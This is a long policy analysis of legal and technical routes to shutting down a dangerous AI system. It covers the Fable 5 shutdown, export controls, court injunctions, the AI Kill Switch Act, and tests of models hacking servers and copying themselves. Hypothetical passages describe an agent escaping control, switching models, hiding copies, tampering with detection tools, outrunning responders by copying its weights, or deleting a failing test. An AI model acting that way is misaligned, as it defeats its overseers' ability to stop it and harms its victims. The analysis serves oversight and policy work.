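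The public notices describe a loss of access but don't establish whether anyone unloaded the models from the chips or locked the stored weights. There was little reason to do either, because the government wanted to keep certain people from using the models, and refusing their requests achieved that. Anthropic and its partners therefore showed that they could block access to a model within hours, which is only part of the procedure for a model that might itself be dangerous.

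The cut-off was also very blunt. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this was because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A few weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a single telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. The difference was that Anthropic had a record of that customer but not of its other users' passports. A developer can carry out an order quickly and narrowly if it refers to something the developer already tracks.

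#### Who lost access, and what it cost them

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It apologised to its customers, but most had no time to prepare. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that sessions in progress began to fail and that new requests went to a weaker model. Work that needed the stronger model would have stopped or got worse, perhaps without the user noticing at first.

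Security teams complained that the shutdown took a tool away from defenders as well as attackers, because companies used the same models to find flaws in their own software. Chris Wysopal, a founder of the security company Veracode, made this point to Roytburg (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access to models that many of them needed for their work. If a developer's own engineers use a model to investigate incidents, withdrawing it could slow their response to the emergency.

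The shutdown may have put extra load on other models. IsDown's history of Anthropic's incidents lists a rise in errors on Opus 4.8 at 10:03 p.m. that evening, just after Fable 5 was shut down. It lists no cause, and Opus 4.8 had similar trouble on several other days that month, so this could be a coincidence. But a developer that diverts millions of requests to an older model should check that it has enough chips to serve them.

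The automatic switch to another model helped customers, but it would be a serious weakness when trying to stop an agent. In the running example, the agent's program could also be set up to switch models. When the developer withdrew the dangerous model, the program would send its next request to an older one and continue the attack, perhaps less skilfully. Responders therefore have to block the agent's keys for every model as well as withdrawing the dangerous one.

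The longer-term effect was a loss of confidence. Roytburg reported the view that investors now had to consider whether the government would switch off Anthropic's main product overnight. In its autumn prospectus, Anthropic warned that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

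#### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, while Fable 5 stayed off. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. That day GitHub re-enabled it in Copilot, and customers were using it on Bedrock again, as Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed by sending it requests. Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* lists the incident as lasting 19 days, the longest it recorded for Anthropic in a year.

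Anthropic had kept the same Fable 5 model but updated its safety classifiers, the automated systems that block risky requests, according to *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, a customer notice from the software company Vercel (Zheng, 2026). Anthropic reports that in over 99% of cases the new classifier stops the technique that Amazon found. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to share information about serious attempts to get past its safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described two weeks of work to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

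Anthropic and the government negotiated these conditions after the shutdown, and for most of the 19 days nobody outside the talks could have known what Anthropic had to do. A published test would have been fairer to Anthropic and more useful to its customers. It would also have made the restart easier to judge, since both sides had reasons to settle: Anthropic was under heavy commercial pressure, and the government faced complaints from industry.

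People still dispute whether the shutdown was necessary. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. That is strong evidence that the finding added little danger. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had not taken the release seriously enough and could have avoided the order by pausing access or fixing the problem. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The government may have had other, undisclosed concerns, but on the public evidence, hundreds of millions of people lost access for almost three weeks over a fairly minor flaw.

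### How an agent that resists would differ

In all of these cases, the customer was an organisation. Parler and Nayara hired lawyers, and Unit 8200 moved its files. None of them created hidden accounts on the provider's machines or falsified the logs the provider used to check whether they had gone. The steps for confirming a shutdown are therefore the least tested, although they would matter most if the customer were an AI agent trying to stay online.

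The June shutdown was even easier. Nobody has suggested that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 tried to prevent it. Anthropic's staff controlled their own systems, knew which partners offered the models and could ask each for help. AWS and GitHub had no reason to refuse, because Anthropic was withdrawing its own product under a government order. The case is good evidence that a cooperative developer can get a model switched off across several clouds in an evening, but weak evidence about what AWS could do if Anthropic refused to cooperate, or if an agent had taken over the accounts Anthropic would use to send the request.

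Anthropic also refused at first. On Friday morning it turned down the officials' requests and let the 90-minute deadline pass because it believed the danger was small. It may well have been right, but a developer that was wrong about its model could believe the same thing just as sincerely, and a provider would lose hours by waiting for that developer's permission.

Speed would matter much more against an agent that was copying itself. At one gigabit per second, four hours and 40 minutes is enough to copy a one-terabyte file twice. Anthropic could take an evening to switch off Fable 5 because the weights were not being copied elsewhere. The developer in the running example would need to cut the agent's outgoing connections within minutes of the hospital's call, before knowing exactly what the agent was doing or whether the model's other customers had to lose service.

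## When a government or court orders the shutdown

If a developer refuses to stop a dangerous system and its compute providers would rather wait, a government or court has to order one of them to act. The order has to reach a company that can carry it out, take effect before the system moves elsewhere, and cover copies that are already running. Lawmakers created most of the powers available in December 2026 for other purposes, such as keeping military technology away from rival countries.

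### Export controls

US export controls limit who may receive sensitive goods, software and technology. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic was the first use of these controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The main advantage of export controls is speed. The US Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter saying that a particular activity now requires a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the letters can be private, and the department has used them fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic got 90 minutes. A company that disagrees has few quick remedies,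 because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

It is much less clear what such a letter can cover. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities. The first is the model's weights, which fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them would not affect ordinary users, only the developer's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. Second, the department could treat dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also need evidence that the developer's filters don't work. Third, the department could control any remote use of the model. Regulators have not traditionally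 treated foreign use of American online software as an export, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to change this.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog identifies other weaknesses in the June letter. One provision the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The essay also suggests Anthropic might have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software. That argument seems weaker, because hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 but almost nobody outside Anthropic and its partners had the software itself. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, which left these questions open.

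Even a valid export control order would be a poor way to stop an agent, because it limits who may use a model but does not require anyone to switch off the machines. A developer that could check its users' nationality could comply and still serve every American customer. The agent in the running example could therefore keep operating if it used an American customer's account. Fable 5 went offline worldwide only because Anthropic had no nationality check.

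### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. Most US sanctions rest on this law. A single order under it can bind the developer, the compute provider and the owner of the data center, because it applies to everyone under US jurisdiction.

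If a foreign company runs the agent on rented American machines, the US Treasury could sanction the company under an existing programme that targets cyberattacks. The compute provider would then have to cut the company off the same day and stop any workload already running.

The law is much harder to apply to an American developer. Government lawyers would have to show that an agent built in California and running in Tennessee is a largely foreign threat. They might point to foreign victims or shareholders, but a judge could easily find this unconvincing. The law also protects the exchange of "informational materials", and a developer could argue that this covers a model's answers. Sanctions could also delay an emergency shutdown, because they can prohibit other companies from providing services to the developer. Engineers at a compute provider might therefore need a Treasury licence before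 they could help.

### Court injunctions

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a judge can fine or jail those who disobey. In the running example, the hospital could ask for one under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. If the hospital shows that it faces immediate and irreparable harm, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it.

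The order binds the defendants and anyone working with them who knows about it, so the hospital could name both the developer and the compute provider as defendants. It could also ask the judge to use the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts make outsiders help carry out their orders. An injunction requires no foreign connection and can cover a model that is already running.

Courts have allowed similar shutdowns of botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. In February 2010 a federal judge granted Microsoft an order that cut off 277 internet domains used to run a botnet called Waledac. In March 2011 Microsoft staff and US marshals removed the servers that controlled another botnet, Rustock, from hosting companies in several American cities. A month later, the Justice Department obtained an order against a third, Coreflood, that let the department run a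 replacement control server and send infected machines a command to stop running the malware. Judges have thus been willing to let machines in commercial data centres be disconnected because of the software on them.

The Rustock case also shows why an injunction can take weeks. Microsoft sued in early February and removed the servers in mid-March, after investigators had worked out which ones mattered. A judge must describe the required action in reasonable detail, so the hospital would have to identify the machines or at least the account. The hospital might also have to provide security, a sum that compensates the developer if the order turns out to be wrong. If a three-day shutdown would cost the developer $30 million in sales, the judge could require more than the hospital has. The federal government does not have to provide security, which is one reason for it to bring the case instead.

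### The EU AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 93 lets it ask a model's provider, normally the developer and not the cloud company that hosts the model, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

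This power covers models that customers already use. The Act defines the recall of an AI system to include disabling it after customers have received it, and recalling a model would presumably include this too.

The Commission's process would probably be too slow for the hospital. The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests anything, and the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond to a proposed measure. The Commission can shorten this period in urgent cases, but it would still need evidence that could survive a challenge in the EU's courts.

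A withdrawal would also apply only to the EU market, so the developer could stop serving Europeans and leave the agent running in Tennessee. The Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission might have no power over an unreleased model that escaped from a test, even if its victims were European.

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls in September to create its own shutdown switch. The headline refers to superintelligences "created in the US", which a British order to British companies would do little to stop.

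| Power | Whom it binds | How fast it works | Whether it covers a running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The company that receives the letter | Within hours | Only use by foreign nationals, and even that is uncertain |
| Emergency economic powers | Everyone under US jurisdiction | The same day against a foreign company; probably much slower against an American one | Yes, if the threat is largely foreign |
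| Court injunction | The defendants and those working with them; sometimes outsiders | A day to several weeks | Yes |
| EU AI Act | The model's provider, normally the developer | Normally more than ten working days | Yes, but only on the EU market |

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a U.S. House bill written for this problem. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The text on Lieu's website, dated ten days before that, would require large AI companies to maintain an off-switch and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

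The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company must comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar route, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Personal, academic and other non-commercial uses are exempt. The department would act through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules and would update the definitions every year.

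Each company would need the technical ability to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The agency would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. In the running example, the agent's program could switch to the earlier version along with the other customers.

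#### The trigger

The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
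- it causes a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these is extremely broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and the bill sets no minimum level of harm. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (press release, Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems "that can cause catastrophic harm", but only one of the four triggers requires any harm.

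This breadth is useful because the department could order a shutdown once a model has started ignoring instructions, even if it has not yet attacked anyone. Standard cloud contracts may give a provider no clear right to act at that point. The department could not act on a warning alone, however, because an incident must already have occurred.

Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI took four days to trace the July attack to its own agents, and under this deadline it could have waited another two weeks before telling the department. In a fast-moving attack, officials would probably hear from the victims first.

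#### The order, the penalties and the appeal

Before issuing an order, the department would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to preserve the weights and the system's operating records, tell affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check compliance themselves, inspecting the site if necessary.

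A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The department would have five days to decide, and if it did not answer, the request would be treated as denied. The company could also take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the system. Anthropic had to negotiate those conditions while its models were offline in June, and another company could have to do the same under this bill.

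The bill sets penalties of up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain the off-switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. For the smallest company covered, with $500 million in annual revenue, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, it is three and a half hours' revenue, and the penalties would take 75 days to reach the maximum EU fine. The bill also lets the department ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would deter a large developer more because its executives could be held in contempt.

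#### Whether cloud companies would have to comply

The bill would apply to some cloud companies, depending on what they sell. A company that runs a developer's model in its own marketplace operates the system and offers it to others, so it would have to comply if it earned enough from doing so. Amazon would probably have to comply, since cloud marketplaces brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If so, the department could order Amazon to stop running the model on Bedrock without waiting for Anthropic to ask.

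A company that only rents out machines probably does not "operate" the models running on them. SpaceX would have duties for its own Grok models if they met the thresholds, but apparently none for the copies of Claude in its data centres, so the department could not use the bill to make SpaceX shut those copies down. Data centre operators and electricity utilities fall outside the bill for the same reason.

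The bill would also be of little help in the scenario in Colgan and colleagues' white paper, in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model and loses control of it. The firm might not earn $500 million from the model, and the developer has no operational control over the firm's copy. The department could order the developer to stop its own service, but the firm's copy would keep running.

The bill might not have covered the attack that preceded it. It applies only to incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach began during a test that used an unreleased OpenAI model. A government lawyer could argue that the attack no longer counted as red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had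 left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have had a reasonable defence. Congress could fix this by making the exclusion end once a system reaches anything outside the test.

#### Where the bill stands

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the U.S. House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its chances in the next House look better than those of most lapsed bills, because Democrats will hold the majority and on 18 November they elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post.

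Lieu faces another bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum.

### California's attempt to bind the computing clusters

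California's SB 1047 would have put shutdown duties on both developers and compute providers. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) discusses the veto.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold close to that in the Kill Switch Act. Developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" before they started training. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, companies operating large computing clusters would have had to check the customer's identity, keep records of access, and be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

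The Kill Switch Act does not include that last duty. It would have helped against a developer that refused to act, because the compute provider would already have had a working procedure for stopping everything in the developer's account. But SB 1047 gave no state official the power to order the provider to use that procedure, so using it would still have required a contractual right or a court order.

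The duty was also better suited to training than to agents, because it applied only to clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. That takes 100,000 chips at a quadrillion operations a second each, or fewer if the chips' faster, less precise arithmetic counts. SpaceX's Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips, would have qualified, but a data centre with 4,000 chips could hold 500 copies of the one-terabyte model without being covered.

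Newsom argued that the bill focused on the largest models regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. In 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. SB 53 does not require an off-switch or place duties on compute providers.

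### Who decides, what stops and when

The federal bill's sponsors say it would fill a gap in the law. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Congressman Ted Lieu wants the government to have clear authority and a clear process. Moran says the bill is compatible with rapid progress because it would only require companies to stay in control of what they build. An opinion article on the website of Lieu's office says such laws would not stop companies from making useful products.

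Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

The bill leaves the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, a political appointee who can act before any judge or independent expert has looked at the evidence. The dispute over Fable 5 shows why that worries people. According to Rozenshtein, some saw the June order as part of a campaign to punish Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called only days earlier for a government power to block dangerous models, but he wanted it to depend on third-party assessments and include protection against favouritism, and the bill contains neither.

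The bill is less clear about what an order would shut off. Its definition of an AI system could cover a model, an agent or a whole product, and stopping one agent would affect far fewer people than stopping the model. The agency would have to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, but the emergency power requires only that an order be proportionate, which leaves much to the judgment of officials working under pressure.

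When a shutdown is justified seems the hardest question to answer from the present text. Advanced models do unintended things every day, so the department could nearly always point to an incident. The proportionality requirement should prevent it from closing a company over a deleted test file, but a developer would have to argue this in court while its model was offline. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring evidence of serious harm, or a credible risk of it, before officials order a complete shutdown.

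The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and attributes the campaign for kill switches to science fiction, which is hard to accept after the July attack. A more serious concern is that a hacker who gained control of the switch could shut down a service that hospitals, banks and the government's own defenders use. Companies would have to protect the switch at least as well as they protect the model.

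These objections seem to justify a narrower power with firmer limits. The government has already carried out one arbitrary shutdown with a letter, so leaving things as they are would not prevent more. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the United States has no trusted process for judging the risks of advanced models and few proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. The bill's milder measures would help with the remedies, but it contains little guidance on how officials should judge the risk.

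### When no company acts

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to stop it. They consider a case in which an agent has escaped its operator's control and the authorities want to cut its electricity, and conclude that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

In this scenario, a mid-sized firm's agent breaks into other organisations and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. That is serious enough to demand action, but probably not enough for a utility's lawyers to disregard the risk of lawsuits. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilisation were ending.

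The white paper identifies five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including backup power at the site, uncertainty about which institutions have the authority to act, and the difficulty of finding the agent's physical location. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a model that only a few enormous sites could have trained could run at a great many smaller, less visible ones.

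#### Cutting the network

Officials would normally try to disconnect the building from the internet before cutting its electricity. A shared data centre may connect to a dozen carriers, and the agent can stay online through any one of them. Each carrier is a separate company with its own lawyers, and some may not know which of their cables serves the right customer.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the best-known federal power over communications, allows the president to close facilities for wire communication, but only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. No president has used it to disconnect a data centre. An agent that steals from hospitals is a poor reason to proclaim a threat of war, and a carrier would have a good argument against complying. A court order naming each carrier would be easier to defend legally, provided that the hospital or the government could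 list them all.

#### Cutting the electricity

Federal emergency powers over electricity exist mainly to keep it flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department direct the generation and delivery of electricity during an emergency, and the department has mostly used it to keep power stations open. Under section 215A, the president can declare a "grid security emergency", after which the department can order measures to protect the grid. This might help if the agent were attacking the grid, but applying it to an attack on a hospital would require a strained reading of the law.

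States regulate the utilities that serve most data centres. A utility must supply its customers and can usually disconnect one without notice only for reasons such as dangerous equipment. A utility that cut power to a shared data centre because of one tenant's software could face claims from every other tenant, so its managers would probably want a court order first.

When a data centre loses grid power, its backup power starts automatically, as designed. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. On 10 July 2024, a power line fault in Northern Virginia disturbed the local voltage, and about 60 data centres, which had been using roughly 1,500 megawatts, switched themselves to backup power within minutes.

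If a data center loses grid power, batteries keep it running until diesel generators start. Operators commonly store enough fuel for a day or two and arrange deliveries if they need more. With 48 hours of fuel and a working connection of one gigabit per second, an agent could copy a one-terabyte file about 20 times. Some AI sites also produce their own electricity, such as Colossus 1, where xAI installed gas turbines. Disconnecting such a site from the grid might change very little.

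Under a Texas law passed in 2025, the state's grid operator can direct large new data centres to use less grid electricity or switch to backup generators during a shortage. Either would relieve the grid, but switching to generators would leave the AI running as before.

#### Why the courts are the realistic route

Cutting grid power to a data centre with backup generators adds little unless officials can also control the site. If the operator cooperates, its staff can turn off the right machines without involving the utility. If the operator refuses, the generators start when the grid connection is cut, and officials still need legal authority to enter and switch them off.

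This supports Colgan and colleagues' view that going to court is the realistic option when private firms won't act voluntarily. A judge can order the data centre operator to stop a particular tenant's machines and authorise marshals to do it if the operator refuses. The order can also protect the operator from some of the tenant's claims. The botnet cases are a rough model because they also involved hidden programs on other people's computers, although those programs could not read their operators' email and plan a response.

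An agent in the white paper's scenario might learn of the case from the firm's messages or a public court record and use the time before the hearing to move elsewhere. Microsoft kept its Rustock lawsuit sealed until marshals had removed the servers. The hospital's lawyers would need the same secrecy, and they would have to discuss the case on systems the agent had not broken into.

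## Copies outside the provider's reach

If the agent gets a copy of the model running on somebody else's machines before the judge signs the court order, the order won't cover the building where that copy is running. The developer's contract with AWS also won't cover it. The contract lets AWS suspend the developer's account on AWS's machines, but it binds only the two companies that made it, so it gives AWS no power over an unauthorised copy on a third company's servers.

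The copy might be running at another cloud company, on servers rented under a false name. That company's terms probably let it suspend the customer, but it won't do so until somebody tells it what the servers are running and convinces it that the warning is genuine. The copy might instead be on a hacked machine. The owner can switch the machine off without anyone's permission, but may not know the copy is there. A company abroad might knowingly run the copy and refuse to stop, and an American court order is hard to enforce against a company with no staff, property or customers in the United States.

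The developer keeps some legal rights that don't depend on a contract. Under trade-secret law, for example, it can sue people who knowingly hold stolen weights, but it has to find them first.

### What a cut-off still stops

An agent can break into other systems while its model stays where it was. In the running example, the agent's program is active inside the hospital's network, but the model that determines its next step still runs on machines the developer rents. Cutting off access to the model therefore stops the agent, unless the program can switch to another company's model.

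A cut-off does not affect weights that have been stolen or leaked. If an employee copies the one-terabyte file and runs it on other servers, suspending the developer's AWS account stops service only for the developer's paying customers, not for the thief. A public leak is worse because nobody knows who has the file. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began offering its LLaMA model to approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to take down the links, but by then anybody could have saved a copy.

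A model might also copy its own weights. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can't normally read its weights. However, an agent that can open the file holding them could copy it and start the model elsewhere. The agent's program usually runs on a different machine from the model, so the agent would first have to break into wherever the developer stores the weights. Cutting the developer off always stops the original, but it prevents the copy only if the provider acts before the copy can run without the original's help.

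Colgan and colleagues write that some agents seem able to "transfer rapidly to almost any device". That is believable for an agent's program, which may be only a few megabytes and can run on a laptop while calling a model over the internet. But the model itself, if it has a trillion parameters, needs a server full of expensive chips.

An unauthorised copy could also stay inside the developer's own systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, worries that agents could secretly run copies there and interfere with the tools meant to find them. In August, she predicted in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that leading models would probably be able to do this within six months. The compute provider could still stop a hidden copy by closing the developer's whole account, but would miss it if it stopped only the copies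 on the developer's list.

### The race between copying and shutting down

When a model is copying itself, a shutdown works only if people are faster than the copy. If both clocks start when the first part of the file leaves, the condition is:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to copy + time to restart

The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the connection speed. A one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second and about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second. The slower end of the connection limits the speed. A data centre may be able to send 100 gigabits per second, but a machine that receives 100 megabits per second would need about 22 hours to download the same file.

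| Connection speed | Time to copy one terabyte | Does a one-hour response beat the transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes per second | About 28 hours | Yes |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 2 hours 13 minutes | Yes |
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes | No |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | No |

In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity. The most severe alerts allow another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, for a total of roughly one hour. That is quick for a company and would leave a day to spare on the slowest connection in the table, but at 10 gigabits per second, the copy would finish before most people had read the alert. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures"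 for severe problems. Limits on outgoing data also help by slowing the copy.

The time needed to restart a copied model helps the provider only if the restart depends on the original model. Suppose the file of weights reaches a new machine after 13 minutes, and the agent needs another 50 to install software and load the weights onto new chips. If the original model is directing that work, the provider can still stop it after an hour, and the file will sit unused. But if a human thief is ready to finish the work, or the agent has left a program that can do so alone, the provider has only the first 13 minutes to act.

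To restart the model from copied weights, an agent also needs enough suitable chips, software to run it, and a way to pay for the machines or use them without paying.

### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

The newest experiment, *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), mostly concerns models that train their offspring instead of copying a weights file. Most of these models have between 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters, and the simplest offspring learns only to repeat the process. An offspring with all the abilities of a trillion-parameter parent would require a huge training run, so copying the file is a much more realistic danger.

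Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, ran the most relevant test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single instruction to break into a particular server and install a working copy of a model and its agent program there. They ran more than 1,000 experiments and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

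| Model | Weights it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% (6 of 37) | 14% |
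| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |

Qwen is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and anyone can download the weights. The number after the hyphen in a model's name is its parameter count in billions. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. Claude's 81% therefore measures how well Claude can break into an easy target and set up a model there, not whether it could steal its own weights from Anthropic.

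In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this. Opus 4.6 did so most often. This suggests that an agent that expected to lose access to its model could also survive the cut-off by installing a freely available model on a hacked server and having it continue the work. The replacement would be less capable than the original, but the developer and its providers would have no way to switch it off.

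The success rate of Anthropic's models on this task rose from 6% in May 2025 to 81% in February 2026. Each rate is based on only a few dozen runs, so Opus 4.6's true rate could plausibly be between 65% and 90%, but even 65% would be far above its predecessors' rates. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Fable 5.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India from three cloud companies, and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. It broke into the second machine and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The three copies took two hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, with no human help, and the researchers then stopped the chain.

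That was one successful demonstration, and most attempts at a chain would fail. In separate laboratory runs, the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, excluding refusals. If those rates applied to one continuous attempt without retries, it would complete all three steps about once in a thousand attempts. A real agent could try again, so the low success rate would be more likely to slow it than to stop it.

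#### What Palisade supplied

The researchers made the task much easier than a real escape. They gave the agent the target's address and told it to copy the model. Each target had a single, fairly simple security flaw, no defences such as intrusion detection, and login details stored where real web applications rarely keep them. Each target also had the right chips and enough storage for the model. The weights were on the agent's own machine, so it didn't have to break into a secure store.

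Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips, but they didn't test whether a model could find any. For the developer in the running example, the missing first step, getting access to the one-terabyte file, probably matters just as much, because an agent without the file has nothing to send, however good it is at breaking into servers.

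#### Earlier tests

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests called RepliBench. RepliBench divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computers, getting the model's weights out of the provider's systems, running them on new machines, and staying online. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeded on 7% of single attempts would meet it if the attempts were independent.

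RepliBench tests the skills separately, so it doesn't show whether a model could combine them. The institute found that models could rent cloud computers and copy weights past simple security, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up agents that stayed online reliably. Cloud companies' identity checks may therefore be a useful barrier, although newer models could be better at getting past them. Air and colleagues report that success in the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

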